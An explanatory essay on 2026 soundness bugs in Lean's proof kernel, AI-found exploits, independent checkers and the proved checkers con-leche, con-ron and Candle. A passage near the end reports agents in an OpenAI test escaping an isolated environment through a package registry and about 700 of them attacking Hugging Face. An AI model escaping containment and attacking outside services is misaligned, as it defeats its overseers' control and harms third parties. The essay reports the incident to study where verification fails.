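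In July, Patrick Hulin, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in how Lean's proof kernel handled "opaque" definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot use. The kernel did not check whether such a definition contained variables that nothing had introduced, as in a formula that mentions *x* without saying what *x* is. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use the bug only from a program running in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain such programs, which run while Lean reads the file. People who suspect a proof should therefore export it and check it separately with a tool called comparator. The bug did not affect people who did this.

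The next one did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a number that fails, and the supposed disproof did not contain one either.

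It exploited a gap in how Lean handles types that contain themselves, such as a family tree defined as a person together with a list of family trees. To deal with such a type, the proof kernel builds an auxiliary one, in effect a special list that holds only family trees. General types such as lists have parameters; a list's parameter specifies the type of its elements. Some types have "phantom" parameters, which the definition names but never uses, and the proof kernel dropped these when it built the auxiliary type. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof kernel never checked the type of the expression supplied for a phantom parameter, so a meaningless expression there could lead to a proof of False.

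Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated gap. When a proof takes a component out of a record, it names the record's type, and this copy didn't verify that name. The AI-assisted proof contained a meaningless expression that passed because of this gap.

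On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the overflow beneath lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour after the report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

### August: faults beneath the logic

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's proof kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and two of the five also affected people who exported and rechecked their proofs.

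*Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes the release of 21 August, which repaired faults outside the rules of logic. One, like the overflow beneath lean-zip, was in the Lean runtime. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and discards the object when the count reaches zero. It stored the count in 32 bits without checking that it fit. An attacker with 18 gigabytes of free memory could make the count overflow, so that the runtime discarded an object the proof kernel was still using, and could turn this into a proof of False. The 18 gigabytes makes sense if the counter overflows at 2³¹, because that many eight-byte references fill about 17 gigabytes.

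Another fault was in GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, which Lean's proof kernel uses for calculations too big for ordinary machine arithmetic. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that in rare cases give wrong results. The portable Linux releases of Lean still used 6.1.2, and nothing had checked the library's version. Lean now requires the newer library and also limits the size of the numbers its kernel will handle.

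The same release fixed a bug that nanoda also had. In Lean, any two proofs of the same statement count as equal, so Lean must not allow anyone to extract data from a proof. For example, one proof of "there is a number greater than 3" might use 4 and another might use 5. If someone could extract the number, 4 would have to equal 5 because the two proofs are equal.

The proof kernel therefore checks whether a value is a proof before taking a component out of it. The function that did this check, `is_prop`, simplified an expression and looked for one particular result. If the simplification got stuck, the function returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression as malformed, and the kernel then allowed the component to be taken out. Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. Lean's source had a second copy of the faulty code in another file, which had to be fixed separately.

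The fourth fault came from a shortcut in how the proof kernel tests whether two expressions are equal. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, if the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it accepted A and C as equal without testing them. Its result for A and C could therefore change from unequal to equal, depending on what it had tested before. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits that used this to make the kernel generate a type and a computation rule that were inconsistent with each other. Lean now stores results only for the exact pairs it has tested, and it rechecks the rules it generates. Nanoda rejected both exploits.

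In September the security company Trail of Bits found a way to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of Lean, this time without any fault in the proof kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was extremely large, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's `native_decide` proof method runs compiled code and accepts the result as true. Combining the two answers gives a contradiction, from which the theorem follows.

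Lean reports such a dependence when a user asks which axioms a theorem uses, so a careful reader would have seen the warning. The SymCrypt team accepts proof methods that run compiled code, so the compiler is part of the trusted base for proofs like theirs.

### Several checkers, then a proved one

After all these repairs, Lean's developers still could not establish by further search that a checker was sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof, whatever the input. Kang and Kim write that one bad example refutes such a claim, but no finite list of passed tests establishes it, however clever the AI that chose the tests.

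One response was to run more checkers. Since October, a single Lean command, `lake check --paranoid`, has been able to export a project and check it with the official proof kernel and four others, inside a sandbox that limits what the process can do to the rest of the computer. The command also runs a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program if its memory is corrupted instead of letting it continue with a wrong answer. Developers test their checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that had 36 checkers by December, according to Breitner.

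Breitner thought the real fix was a checker that came with its own proof. At the end of July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in a second, simpler system based on set theory. When it simplified one expression to another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. Like translation validation for seL4, this would have checked each result without proving anything about the program in general. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. But the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, so he abandoned it.

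For its successor, con-leche, Claude wrote a general proof under Breitner's close supervision. It establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each value of the type to a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura states two assumptions behind the theorem. The set theory used for the model must be consistent, and the official Lean proof kernel must have been right to accept the proof about con-leche. The second looks circular, since bugs in that kernel prompted the work, but the theorem still helps a good deal. An attacker now needs a false proof that con-leche accepts, which can exist only if the theorem is wrong. Reviewers can concentrate on that one theorem, and other checkers can examine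 its proof.

The first assumption cannot be removed entirely. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so somebody has to assume a stronger system. This assumption is the least worrying item in the trusted base because mathematicians have worked with set theory for more than a century.

Proving software correct usually makes it slower to write and sometimes slower to run. Con-leche, however, executes 31% fewer instructions than the official proof kernel when checking all of Mathlib. It checks the library's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

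### Why con-leche needed a counterpart in Rust

Con-leche is a Lean program, so it needs the Lean compiler and runtime to run. The theorem covers the checking algorithm but not the compiler or runtime. The August overflow was in the runtime.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, still relies on a compiler and a runtime, but different ones. Using the same reasoning as diverse double-compiling, De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both toolchains, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against faults of this kind.

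Both toolchains have flaws. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a short program that Anthropic reported in December. The program is written in supposedly safe Rust but reads discarded memory, because of a fault that had been in the Rust compiler for more than seven years. This does not weaken the pair much, since an attacker would need a proof that triggers faults in both the Lean and Rust toolchains and gets both checkers to accept it.

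A more awkward gap is in the code that handles a verified checker's input and output. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes verified checkers that AI agents built to check the results of automatic solvers. The checkers rely on parsers to convert input files into the form the verified part works on, and no human had read those parsers. The paper also notes that the output needs verifying, because a checker can reach the right verdict and print the wrong one. IronFleet's build program had a similar bug, which treated a prover crash as a success.

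### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof was too long for people to read before deciding whether to believe it, so they ran checkers on it, and Sutherland (2026) logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

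| Checker | Result on the first day |
|---|---|
| Official proof kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Accepted the full proof in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the full proof in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined to give a verdict |

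The last row is not evidence against the proof, because the older versions did not support one kind of type that the proof uses. A sound checker accepts nothing false, but it may still refuse valid proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-ron was among the checkers that had accepted the proof a day later.

In their statement, the checkers' verdicts are one of four criteria. Dozens of people also compiled the library and got the same exported file. Experts had already examined Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools compared that definition with the theorem Alpöge had proved, since a file of 17 million lines could easily contain a statement that only looked like the Riemann hypothesis. The checkers worked on an inert export of about 62 gigabytes, so no malicious program hidden in the Lean source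 could interfere with them.

Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-cutting fault that Trail of Bits found. Exploiting that fault in a proof requires trusting compiled code, which adds an extra axiom. An audit found that the library's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not exploit the fault.

### Candle, verified down to machine code

HOL Light's small proof kernel also depended on OCaml, the larger language it was written in. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two weaknesses in OCaml. One feature, "object magic", lets a programmer get around the type system that protects theorems from forgery. Programs could also change a string after creating it, so somebody could prove a theorem and then edit a name inside it to make it state something else, without breaking any rule in the kernel.

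Candle closes these gaps. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, the language with a verified compiler. In *Candle* (2022), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues prove that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The proof also covers the CakeML compiler, which Candle uses to compile users' commands as they enter them. Candle's theorem therefore extends to the machine instructions, while Con-leche's covers only the algorithm.

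Candle also has a trusted base. It includes HOL4, the proof assistant that checked Candle's proof, and an assumption stronger than Candle's logic, which is needed because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the logic cannot prove its own consistency. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists an x86-64 Linux machine and a C compiler among the requirements. Theorems leave Candle through a special channel, and a function in an ordinary C file prints them. A bug in that function could misprint a theorem that Candle had proved correctly.

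Candle also can't replace con-leche, because the Riemann hypothesis proof is in Lean's logic and Candle checks proofs in a simpler one. A simpler logic makes it easier to verify a checker down to machine code, but users of the proof assistant have to build more of their mathematics by hand.

### What independence buys

Two days after the Collatz proof was publicly reported as a bug, Paulson wrote that he doubted independent checkers help at all. He compared storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it has broken down too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel.

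The factual part of this was out of date within days. De Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake that Selsam found in the first search. These were deliberate tests, not false theorems that someone had believed, but a check that rejects a planted error would reject the same error in a real proof.

The July and August faults are a fairer measure of a second checker's value. Nanoda and lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had different weak points.

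| Fault in the official proof kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters | Rejected the bad proof, except in an outdated version | Had the same bug |
| Reference-count overflow | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |
| `is_prop` mistake | Had the same bug | Probably unaffected |
| Combined equality answers | Rejected the bad proofs | Not reported |

Lean4lean's weakness is that it is a port, and ports preserve the original's mistakes. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* reproduces the developers' warning that they derived lean4lean from the official C++ code and that it is "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda's author wrote separate code in another language and still made the `is_prop` mistake. Knight and Leveson would have predicted this, because two programmers who read the same rules can overlook the same awkward case.

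The Collatz proof also shows how an attacker can get around independent checkers. The chance that an honest mistake gets past two checkers is the product of two small chances, as with two compilers, but an attacker can look for a hole in each checker and build a proof that exploits both. Each extra checker adds to the attacker's work but does not divide the risk by a fixed factor. The Lean developers' advice to update nanoda whenever Lean is updated follows from this, since an attacker who can use a published bug in an old version only has to find a hole in the other checker.

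Paulson's second argument has held up better. Lean's proof kernel has built-in support for many kinds of types, and the Collatz bug was in that support. Several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from its built-in handling of recursive functions. HOL Light and its relatives construct recursive types and functions from a few primitive rules, outside the proof kernel. Paulson admits that this work is laborious and "really is like breaking rocks", but a mistake in it cannot create a false theorem.

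A tool from Breitner's abandoned checker does part of this for Lean by constructing every such type out of five basic ones. It caught both exploits of the equality shortcut. Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic of the official proof kernel and updating con-leche's proof to match.

### Where the risk goes

Even with a perfect checker, a safety claim depends on other things. Kang and Kim name four places the risk moves to once a program has a safety proof. The first is the checker, which con-leche and Candle address directly.

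The second is the theory in which the proof takes place. For claims that nothing bad ever happens, the theory only needs to be consistent. Suppose it proves a program safe, but some input breaks the program after a finite number of steps. Even a weak theory of arithmetic can confirm those steps, so the theory would also prove the program unsafe and would be inconsistent.

The third is the definition of safety, which can be too weak, like the specification that accepted −1000 as the smallest number in a list. The fourth is the match between the model in the proof and the system people deploy. This match was a problem for the seL4 gate built for an x86 computer, and it is a problem for every proof that leaves out timing.

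Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth place with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment with its production safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through the software package registry, which had restricted internet access while the rest of the environment had none, and roughly 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure. A proof would have helped only if the formal model behind it had included the registry and the flaws that the agents chained together.

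Mathematicians share the first three concerns but see no need to re-examine them for each theorem. They do not have the fourth, because the zeta function has no deployed version that could differ from its definition. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine does have a deployed version, and the adversaries they have in mind would look for ways it differs from its definition.
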